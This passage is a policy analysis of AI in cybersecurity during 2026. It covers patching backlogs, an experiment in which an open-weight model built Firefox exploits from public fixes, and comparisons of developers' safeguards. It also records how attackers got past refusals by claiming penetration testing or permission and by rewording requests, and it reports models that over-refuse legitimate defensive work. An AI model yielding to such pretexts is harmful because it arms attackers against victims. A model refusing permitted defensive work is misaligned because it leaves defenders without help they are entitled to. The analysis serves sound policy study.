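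Claude's severity ratings also waste maintainers' time. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Volunteers who want to deal with the worst problems first can't rely on Claude's ratings to find them.

Repairs go faster when the organisation that finds a flaw also owns the code. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to these companies fixing their own software, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a formal disclosure process. Careful checking also seems to help. KIberblick, which runs a small AI search for flaws in open-source projects, checks every finding before reporting it and includes a reproducible demonstration. It says maintainers have fixed 80%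 of the 120 flaws it has reported, although such a small programme avoids most of the problems Anthropic has.

Companies with paid security staff also have more findings than they can handle. In a July survey of more than 80 senior US security leaders, 37% said the biggest barrier to securing the software they depend on was finding more flaws than they could fix, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Only 11% planned to direct their next spending toward finding more flaws.

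Glasswing's head start was short compared with these delays. Fasano and colleagues credit Glasswing with helping defenders before attackers had similar models, but wrote in September that "those models have now arrived". Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 less than five months after Glasswing began. At about that time, Anthropic knew of 421 patches in open-source projects. The partners had probably fixed many more flaws in their own products, but nobody has published a total.

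### How a public fix can help attackers

Fixing a flaw can also reveal it, because open-source developers usually change their code in public. An attacker can read a security fix and work out what was wrong before users have installed it. The time between a fix's publication and its installation is called the patch gap. Exploiting this gap used to take skill and a lot of work, which limited how many attackers tried.

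In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI tested whether an open-weight model could now do this. They chose Firefox because Mozilla publishes security fixes in its source code before it ships them to users. Mozilla describes the fixes there as ordinary improvements, as KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) explains. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 a Firefox version, some simple tools and only the information that was public on the day that version was released. They told it to look for fixes that users did not yet have, and then gave it no further help. It had up to 48 hours to build a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything.

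GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. An attacker starting from nothing might therefore pay far more than $1,000 for the first attack, but could reuse the preparation for later versions.

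Similar attempts against Google's Chrome, which also cost around $100,000, failed. Chrome may be better protected, but Ament and colleagues caution that better instructions or a stronger model might succeed. They ran the tests before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which may be better at this work.

The Firefox result is also limited because GLM-5.3 could not attack the most recent versions using the published fixes alone and needed a second flaw that was not public. Mozilla repaired that flaw on 27 October, which should make later attacks of this kind harder. An attacker would also have to get people to visit the page. Still, none of the companies hosting the model for the researchers blocked their requests.

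These results make it more important to get fixes to users quickly. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. If a fix becomes public one day after a release and goes out in the next one, it reaches the first users six days later. An attacker who needs 12 to 48 hours to build a working attack would have four to five and a half days to use it before the update ships, and longer against anyone who delays installing it. Many organisations take much longer than a week. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, according to the rating agency Moody's.

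Early access can therefore make some users less safe for a while. When a defender uses a restricted model to find an unknown flaw and publishes the fix, attackers can use the fix to locate the flaw, even if their own models could not have found it. In the game that Landolt and colleagues studied, an attacker starting from nothing needed between 7 and 12 weeks to find a flaw and write an exploit, while GLM-5.3 took at most two days with the published fixes. The head start helps only if the fix reaches most users before attackers can use it to write an exploit.

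Ament and colleagues suggest keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and moving them from test versions to the main release faster. Private fixes are awkward for open-source projects, where outsiders expect to see and review changes as developers make them. Closed source code may not hide flaws for long either, since Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work out flaws in Windows by studying Microsoft's updates.

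### Whether extra computing favours attack

An attacker can spend more on computing by letting a model try repeatedly, because it is easy to tell when an attack has worked. The Firefox experiment relied on this, with GLM-5.3 abandoning failed approaches and continuing until the page could read the file. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic similarly turned a known Linux flaw into an exploit that gave full control of a computer, in under a day and for less than $2,000.

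Defenders can use extra computing in the same way to find flaws, since a crash or a working demonstration confirms the result. But running the model longer on repairs may just produce more patches for someone to review, because a patch can pass the tests and still be incomplete, as the 1Password results show. Investigating a break-in has a similar problem, because no test confirms that the model has found every stolen password or every machine the intruder reached.

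This suggests that extra computing helps attackers more than it helps the defenders who repair software or investigate incidents. However, this is an inference from separate experiments, none of which compared attackers and defenders on the same budget. The failure against Chrome also shows that an attacker can spend a lot and get nothing.

### What happened in autumn 2026

The CVE list, the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, gained more than 100,000 entries in 2026 by mid-November, more than twice the figure for all of 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck, which had counted 93,450 new entries by 9 November, attributes most of the increase to AI. Large vendors have repaired flaws at a similar pace. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October alone, more than in any previous full year, according to Krebs on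 Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

Clubic also reports that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. Because the total number of flaws has doubled, a steady share would mean twice as many exploited flaws, or about 1,400 of the first 100,000 flaws of 2026 compared with fewer than 700 from 2025. The number for 2026 could still rise, because attackers have had little time to use the newest flaws. Many of the extra flaws may also be minor ones that nobody would have recorded before, and these would lower the share without making anyone safer.

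Attackers have rarely used the flaws that Anthropic found. VulnCheck linked 442 CVE entries to the company and knew of only two that attackers had exploited. The general rate of exploitation would predict about six, so the difference could be chance. VulnCheck treats the low number as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The low number could equally mean that early discovery let maintainers fix the flaws before attackers used them.

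The most serious test came in October with PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. Security researchers had found two critical flaws in PHP during audits that used OpenAI and Google models. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026), PHP's developers shipped emergency fixes on 21 October. News had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit the flaws before website owners could update. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

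By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass exploitation (*PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026). Since attackers could use the flaws within days, website owners' quick reaction probably helped prevent mass attacks. But this emergency made headlines, and owners can't close their sites for each of the thousands of other flaws disclosed every month.

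In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. Some of the agents ran on cheap open models and others on illicitly resold access. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) adds that the agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind. It thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

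### Lambert's forecast about an open-weight Mythos

Lambert argued in early October that withholding Mythos may have been unnecessary, because attackers already had access to a comparable model and the damage had been limited. GLM-5.3 had reached the level of the April Mythos model, and its weights had been public for over a month, with little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had accidentally come out as an open-weight model in April. Attacks would have increased, but as an acceleration of existing trends and not a sudden jump in risk. Lambert was criticizing language such as that of the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster".

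Lambert revisited his forecast in a new post on 30 October, after the PHP emergency and a series of other disclosures. He largely stands by it but is nervous about it, and says he is not a cyber security expert. He now doubts that "fine" was the right word for the expensive, forced change he expects in how the industry works with software. He also gives more credit to those in the AI safety community who had predicted a period of instability without calling it a catastrophe. The Firefox experiment reassures him somewhat, because an attacker who found an exploit would still have to set up a website and bring victims to it.

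The rise in attacks since September fits Lambert's prediction of an acceleration. But events after August are an imperfect guide to what would have happened if attackers had had the model in April. By the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, Mozilla had fixed its 271 flaws, open-source maintainers had patched about 400 more, and Glasswing's partners had had almost five months to work on their own products. In April, all of those flaws would still have been open.

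This objection depends on how many flaws were fixed, and most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had found were still unpatched in August. Attackers with GLM-5.3 could presumably have found many of them too. If attackers have not exploited these flaws on a large scale, the reason may be that flaws are harder to exploit profitably than to find, or that criminals are slow to adopt new tools. Either would also have limited the damage in April.

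## Whether uneven safeguards across developers put defenders at a disadvantage

If one AI model refuses to help an attacker, the attacker can try another. Defenders are often less free to switch, so they could end up worse equipped than attackers if one company's safeguards are strict and another's are weak. Whether this happens depends on how much safeguards differ, which models attackers use, and whether safeguards are what holds defenders back.

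### How eight developers compare

The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, on offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

GLM-5.2's refusals seem to depend more on what the user admits to than on the kind of work. In a US government test from July, CAISI sent the model 30 requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, and it refused most of them. Publicly known jailbreaks hardly helped, and often made its answers less detailed. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building an exploit without any stated bad intent, it never refused. Axios had already reported in June that some criminal hackers got past the refusals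 just by telling the model that they wanted to protect their company from attacks.

By contrast, Opus 4.7 refused SaferAI's test requests even though they were for legitimate research. This result doesn't show how often the model would refuse routine defensive work, because a test of offensive skill consists of the requests a cautious model is most likely to refuse.

Closed models also differ in how hard they are to jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, another nonprofit, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost of finding one at more than $14,000. The cost was $24 for xAI's Grok 4.5 in cyber security and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro overall. These amounts measure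 how hard the search is with FAR.AI's own tools, and FAR.AI expects skilled attackers to find many more jailbreaks. The results date from July and may be out of date, because a provider can repair a hosted model.

The best evidence on DeepSeek's safeguards comes from actual attacks. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's Flash models had no observable safeguards when attackers described their work as penetration testing.

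| Developer | Form of release | Default treatment of dual-use cyber requests | Vetted access | Outside results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Hosted; Mythos only for approved users | Fable 5 blocks exploit writing and break-in tests, and a large fraction of lower-risk work | Three levels, open to applications | No universal jailbreak found for Fable 5; Opus 4.7 refused too often for SaferAI to score |
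| OpenAI | Hosted; strongest cyber models only for approved users; gpt-oss as open weights | General models refuse most advanced exploit work | Daybreak Blue and Red | No universal jailbreak found for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Google | Hosted (Gemini) | Unclear | Unclear | Universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro at under $300 |
| xAI | Hosted (Grok) | Unclear | Unclear | Universal cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $24 |
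| Meta | Open weights (Llama) | Separate filter, which hosts can leave off | Unclear | Not in FAR.AI's test |
| Z.ai | Staged, ending in public weights | GLM-5.2 refuses openly malicious requests but helps build exploits | For GLM-5.3 on Z.ai's own service | GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks; Anthropic bypassed GLM-5.3's refusals in 64% to 100% of attempts |
| DeepSeek | Public weights | Flash models help when the user calls the work penetration testing | Not needed for downloaded copies | V4 seemed easier to jailbreak than GLM-5.2 in CAISI's tests |
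| Moonshot | Public weights | Unclear; Moonshot cut hacking data from K3.1 Pro | Not needed for downloaded copies | K2.6 seemed easier to jailbreak than GLM-5.2 in CAISI's tests |

"Unclear" is common in the third column because most outside tests measure how well a model resists attackers. A model could do very well on these tests and still refuse to help half of all defenders.

Safeguards vary among closed models as well as between closed and open-weight ones. In July, an attacker whom Fable 5 had refused could have turned to Grok 4.5, another closed model, instead of downloading an open-weight one. Grok's provider could still log that attacker's requests and close the account, which nobody can do to someone running the open-weight GLM-5.2 privately.

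### Why attackers could come out ahead

Attackers will tend to use whichever sufficiently capable model restricts them least, and they can ignore licences and export rules or buy access to someone else's account. Defenders have less choice. A security company's contract with a client may forbid it from sending data to an outside provider. A government may ban foreign models from its networks, and a small team may be unable to afford the hardware for a large open-weight model. Even defenders who could use a Chinese model may not want to. Saxe considers it a serious risk to let models under Beijing's indirect control run commands on companies' live servers.

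So when a closed provider tightens its filter, attackers can leave, while some defenders have to stay and accept more refusals.

A simple calculation makes the argument more precise. Suppose each user picks the model that gives the highest value of

capability × chance that the model serves the request.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that closed model X has a capability of 0.9 and serves 5% of attackers' requests, 40% of those from unvetted defenders and 95% of those from vetted defenders. Open-weight model Y has a capability of 0.7 but serves everyone.

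Attackers would get 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 from X, so they choose Y and get 0.70. Unvetted defenders who aren't allowed to use Y get 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.36, about half as much as the attackers. Vetted defenders get 0.86.

Now suppose X's provider tightens its filter, so that it lets through 1% of attackers' requests and 20% of unvetted defenders' requests. Vetted defenders have looser safeguards, so the change doesn't affect them.

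| Task and filter | Attackers | Unvetted defenders barred from Y | Unvetted defenders allowed to use Y | Vetted defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models can do the task, original filter | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Both models can do the task, tighter filter | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Only X can do the task, original filter | 0.045 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| Only X can do the task, tighter filter | 0.009 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.86 |

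If both models can do the task, the tighter filter takes nothing from attackers, who weren't using X anyway, but halves what the barred defenders get. The provider could loosen the filter considerably without helping attackers, who would gain from switching back to X only if it served more than 0.7/0.9, or 78%, of their requests.

The last two rows are the exception because Y can't do the task, so attackers have to use X. Every group of defenders is then better off than the attackers. Tightening the filter in this case cuts what attackers get by four-fifths but also halves what unvetted defenders get, so the provider has to weigh one effect against the other.

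The barred defenders in the first row are worse off because X often refuses them and something keeps them from using Y. Defenders who can use Y do at least as well as the attackers, and probably better, since they could try X first and turn to Y only when X refuses. That would give them 0.40 × 0.9 + 0.60 × 0.7 = 0.78. Attackers using both models in the same way would get 0.71, and each attempt would leave a record with X's provider.

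The example also leaves out repeated attempts. If each attempt at X had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who made 14 attempts would succeed at least once about half the time. Whether the attacker can make that many attempts depends on account monitoring, so a provider with a good filter and poor monitoring may serve far more attackers than its refusal rate suggests. A defender with no AI may also be safe against a capable attacker if the software is up to date, so a score of 0.70 against 0.36 does not mean that the attacker wins.

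How often the exception applies depends on how good the open-weight models are. In June it still applied to long attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 solved none of a set of multi-stage attack challenges, although it often completed the early stages. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on networks that require such attacks. OpenAI's newest models can still do things that no open-weight model can, but if the lag that AISI measured in July still holds, a strict filter on those skills would make attackers wait only four to seven months for an open-weight substitute.

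### Which models attackers use

The most direct evidence comes from ARTEX, a free program that lets a language model break into computer systems with little human help. A developer known as "Autumn-27" published it in July 2026 for authorised security testing. Users supply the model, and ARTEX works with Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi. According to the FBI, criminals and other attackers have used ARTEX since at least August. In one campaign they stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

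Attackers using ARTEX could choose between closed and open-weight models, and Chinese models were the most common on the installations they controlled. The FBI attributes the dominance of DeepSeek's Flash models to their capability, low cost and lack of observable safeguards.

This fits the idea that attackers look for an adequate model with few restrictions. But the FBI gives three reasons for the choice without saying how much each one mattered, and price may matter as much as safeguards. More capable open-weight models were available from August, and anyone who can run them can also remove their refusals, yet attackers still mostly chose a cheap model. If price was the main reason, many of them would have ignored expensive closed models even if those had no filters.

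Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) saw a similar pattern in the attacks it reported in November. It said attackers were combining programs like ARTEX with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The NCSC doesn't give the share of each or say which models the resellers sell access to. If some of them sell access to closed models, then attackers still find those models worth paying for. A resold account hides the attacker's identity and makes a ban less disruptive, but the provider's filter still screens every request unless the account belongs to a vetted user.

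Johnson also cites Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, which is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Loui said that the safeguards on older models such as DeepSeek's are easy to overcome, and that an attacker who gets a refusal can start a new session. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave the agent only rudimentary instructions, and it found and exploited a flaw in 90 minutes.

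In an earlier assessment of the threat up to 2027, the NCSC thought it almost certain that most groups other than highly capable states would use or adapt commercial and open-source models instead of building their own.

Some attackers still use closed models. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The security firm OALABS Research obtained his working files. In more than 1,000 sessions, Opus 4.5 flagged nine violations of the usage rules and GPT-5.2 flagged one. Each time, he reworded the request less aggressively, insisted that he had permission, and got what he wanted.

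In the terms of the example, model X almost always did what this attacker asked. He had no reason to look for an open-weight model, and defenders could presumably make the same requests just as easily, so safeguards put nobody at a disadvantage. Anthropic introduced its blocking cyber filters after Opus 4.5. The closed models of mid-2026 would probably have refused him far more often, and the attackers who started using ARTEX in August faced those stricter models. Filters may therefore have pushed some attackers towards open-weight models. The timing only suggests this, because open-weight models also became much better at hacking over the same months.

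Everyone who reports on attackers sees only some of them. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out that Anthropic can observe misuse only of its own models, and that sophisticated attackers may choose open-source ones to avoid being watched. Careless attackers are also more likely to appear in published cases. The man in Addis Ababa, for example, edited his CV on the server he was attacking from, which revealed his full name to OALABS. A disciplined group running a modified model on its own hardware would leave much less evidence, so public reports probably understate how much capable attackers use open-weight models privately.

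The evidence supports the first half of the argument for ordinary break-ins. Attackers have adequate models that rarely refuse them, and many use those models. Skill still limits what they can do. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios in June that many of the AI-written exploits seen in real attacks weren't very good.

### Whether safeguards are what holds defenders back

The second half of the argument is that safeguards cause defenders to fall behind. The strongest evidence is still Hugging Face's experience in July, when hosted models refused to help with much of its investigation of a break-in. But defenders have other problems that would remain without any filters.

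David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, gave a different explanation in September, which does not involve safeguards. Part of his explanation is that success is easier to check in attack than in defence. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, whereas a defender works on live systems, where a faulty patch can cut off remote access for a whole company, so someone has to consider each defensive action and take responsibility for it. Chismon concluded that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

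The attacks that the NCSC described in November also needed little skill to prevent. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that AI let attackers find weaknesses such as forgotten keys and unprotected interfaces in minutes. A better model might help organisations find these weaknesses first, but organisations could have fixed most of them without asking any model for an exploit. The attacks were noisy, so defenders had a good chance of noticing them with ordinary monitoring.

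Organisations in Project Glasswing had looser safeguards, but the project sped up finding flaws far more than repairing them. This also suggests that safeguards are not the main obstacle for defenders.

Safeguards do put defenders at a disadvantage, but the effect seems to be concentrated in certain kinds of work. Analyzing malware, investigating a break-in and testing whether a patch stops an exploit all involve attack code, which filters are built to catch. Routine tasks such as installing updates and removing old accounts don't involve attack code. Safeguards most affect specialists without vetted access, whose work may protect many others. Comparing how quickly vetted and unvetted teams finish the same jobs would show how large the effect is, but no provider has published such a comparison.

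### What each side gets right

Saxe rejects restriction more firmly than anyone else in this debate. Saxe argued in June that before GLM-5.2, attackers who used leading models had to accept that the provider was recording their methods and targets. GLM-5.2 let them avoid this monitoring, at a time when the US had just shut down Mythos, a model that ran on closely watched servers. Saxe wants developers to offer closed models widely, monitor their use and respond quickly to abuse, so that defenders can use the best tools. Defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and can check software before they release it.

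The example supports this proposal wherever an adequate open-weight model exists. The evidence on monitoring is mixed. ARTEX users mostly chose models that nobody monitored, as Saxe would predict. The man in Addis Ababa worked for more than 1,000 sessions where the providers could monitor him, and the records that exposed him came from a server. Monitoring would have to work much better than that to replace filters.

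Saxe also wants American companies to publish stronger open-weight models, and accepts that attackers would benefit. Saxe thinks democracies depending on Chinese models would be more dangerous than that, and doubts that anyone can stop capabilities from spreading. This view is more about relations between states than cyber safeguards, and a reader could reject it and still accept the proposal for closed models.

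Clem Delangue of Hugging Face cites his company's own experience to argue that open systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated. According to The Next Web, he thinks the industry should not publish dangerous capabilities at all, because hospitals cannot adapt as quickly as ransomware gangs, which can change their tactics within a week.

Delangue is right that an open-weight model can be very useful to a team with the hardware and skill to use it, but as Papadatos points out, most victims are not such teams. In the example, if a new release raised Y's capability from 0.7 to 0.85, attackers would gain 0.15 and the defenders barred from Y would gain nothing. Papadatos's remedy would help only with future models, and only if every capable developer adopted it.

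Greg Brockman of OpenAI warned that open-weight models would speed up attacks. The NCSC's November findings fit that warning, though they don't establish how much of the rise came from the newest models. The Next Web notes that Anthropic used to object to open-weight models mainly because of the theft of its intellectual property, and now objects mainly on safety grounds. That could reflect a change of tactics or a real change in the danger.

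Anthropic's case is strongest where its models can do something no substitute can. Its rule against letting Fable 5 find flaws that other models would miss matches the last two rows of the table. The case is weaker for the stricter June filter, which Anthropic says added almost no protection.

Uren thinks governments should prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model like Mythos at home, by spending less effort on safeguards and more on securing their own and companies' systems. The NCSC's findings support this priority. Safeguards can still help in the meantime, because securing old systems takes years, and delaying attackers' access to the most advanced skills by a few months matters more while those systems are exposed.

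### Vetting that several providers accept

A defender approved for OpenAI's Daybreak who also wants Anthropic's Mythos has to apply again. A shared scheme would let several companies accept the same check. In the example, vetting raises a defender from 0.36 to 0.86, more than any other remedy, and does not help attackers as long as the checks work.

Both companies already verify identity and ask what work the applicant does, so they could share at least that part of the vetting. Smaller developers that can't afford their own vetting department might then loosen safeguards for defenders too. A national incident response team or a professional body could run the checks, which would also partly address the criticism that AI companies decide who gets to defend themselves.

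A shared scheme would make mistakes more harmful. Someone who stole one approved identity might get looser safeguards from every participating provider, and a defender who was wrongly rejected would have nowhere else to apply. Providers may also disagree about whom to trust, such as companies that supply the military or the police. Under a more modest version, providers would share only the proof of identity and professional record, and each would decide what access to give. A provider that found misuse could warn the others.

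Neither version helps a victim who had not applied before the attack.

### Common minimum safeguards

FAR.AI proposes a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a set of defences that at least some leading developers already use. It argues that Grok's and Gemini's weaknesses all involve known types of attack, so xAI and Google could fix them without new research. Governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models to test most closely.

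Adding a third model to the example shows what such a standard could achieve. Suppose hosted model Z has a capability of 0.85 but serves attackers 95% of the time because it is easy to jailbreak. Attackers then choose Z and get 0.81. If the minimum standard makes Z's provider raise its safeguards to X's level, attackers go back to Y and get 0.70. Strengthening Z's safeguards further would not lower that figure. Common safeguards on closed models cannot reduce the capability available to attackers below that of the best open-weight model they can run.

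If a standard counts only successful jailbreaks, a developer could also pass it by refusing nearly all security work, and defenders who had relied on Z's looser filter would lose another option. A second test could measure how many legitimate requests the model completes, using, for instance, log files, malware samples and patches from past incidents. Publishing both results would reveal filters that block misuse only because they also block much legitimate work.

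For open-weight models, a minimum standard could require testing without refusals before publication, but it could not keep a filter switched on afterwards.

### Open-weight models for defenders

ORF Middle East argues that most countries should build their cyber defence on open-weight models, rather than treat them only as a fallback. It recommends that governments fund domestic open-weight models and pool their testing capacity. For countries whose hospitals and banks may never pass an American company's vetting, this may be the only plan within their control.

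Of the remedies in the example, letting defenders use existing open-weight models has the least downside. It raises the barred defenders from 0.36 to at least 0.70 and doesn't help attackers, who already have Y. An employer could do this by changing a purchasing rule, or by checking one model in advance and running it on isolated machines. The second option would also reduce Saxe's concern about Chinese models on live servers. A government could pay for shared hardware that small organisations could use during an incident.

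Publishing a new, stronger open-weight model is a different decision. If Y's capability rose to 0.8, attackers and the defenders allowed to use it would both have a capability of 0.8. The gap between them would stay closed, but attackers would be more dangerous to everyone who wasn't using the model.

Specialised models might avoid some of this trade-off. The Next Web reports that Cisco has released Antares, a set of open-weight models that search code for vulnerabilities. Attackers can search code too, but they have to do more of the work themselves if the model is trained to find flaws and not to exploit them. Mistral, a French developer, released Shieldstral, an open-weight filter that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers could use it to help block misuse.

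### The US bills and the White House accord

Members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI by early December 2026, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in ways that matter for safeguards:

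- Representative Lori Trahan's **FRONTIER Act** sets no binding federal safety standards, so on its own it would not require a common minimum.
- Senator Adam Schiff's **MONITOR Act** would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A regulator could make approval depend on how well safeguards work, and could ask for a stricter test of a model whose weights will be public.
- The **SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would cover something like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models more clearly than it would cover a customer who misuses a model on purpose.

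Any of these could raise the weakest safeguards among American closed models, but none could recall GLM-5.3 or DeepSeek's models from people who have already downloaded them. A law that made American providers stricter without making it easier for defenders to get approval would lead to the outcome in the second row of the table, where attackers keep 0.70 and unvetted defenders drop to 0.18. Legislators could avoid this by requiring providers to report how often they block legitimate security work and to decide on defenders' applications within a fixed time.

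The White House has so far relied on voluntary commitments. One framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly leaves out open-source ones, according to The Next Web. On 29 September, companies signed a later agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for all AI). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

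The accord therefore covers all five American developers in the comparison and none of the three Chinese ones. Auditors could check whether a company's filters work as described, and xAI and Google would have the most to explain if the auditors repeated FAR.AI's tests. It is too early to tell whether the minimum standards will address misuse by customers at all, because "internal controls" could mean only how a company secures its own models and research.

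Chinese rules might fill part of the gap, but Graham Webster of Stanford told reporters that they target political content and social stability more than catastrophic cyber or biological misuse. Xi Jinping has endorsed open weights while stressing human control over AI. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 in June, but two months later it delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights, although no American law required it to. Some Chinese developers may therefore be open to common rules for release, even if the two governments agree on little else.
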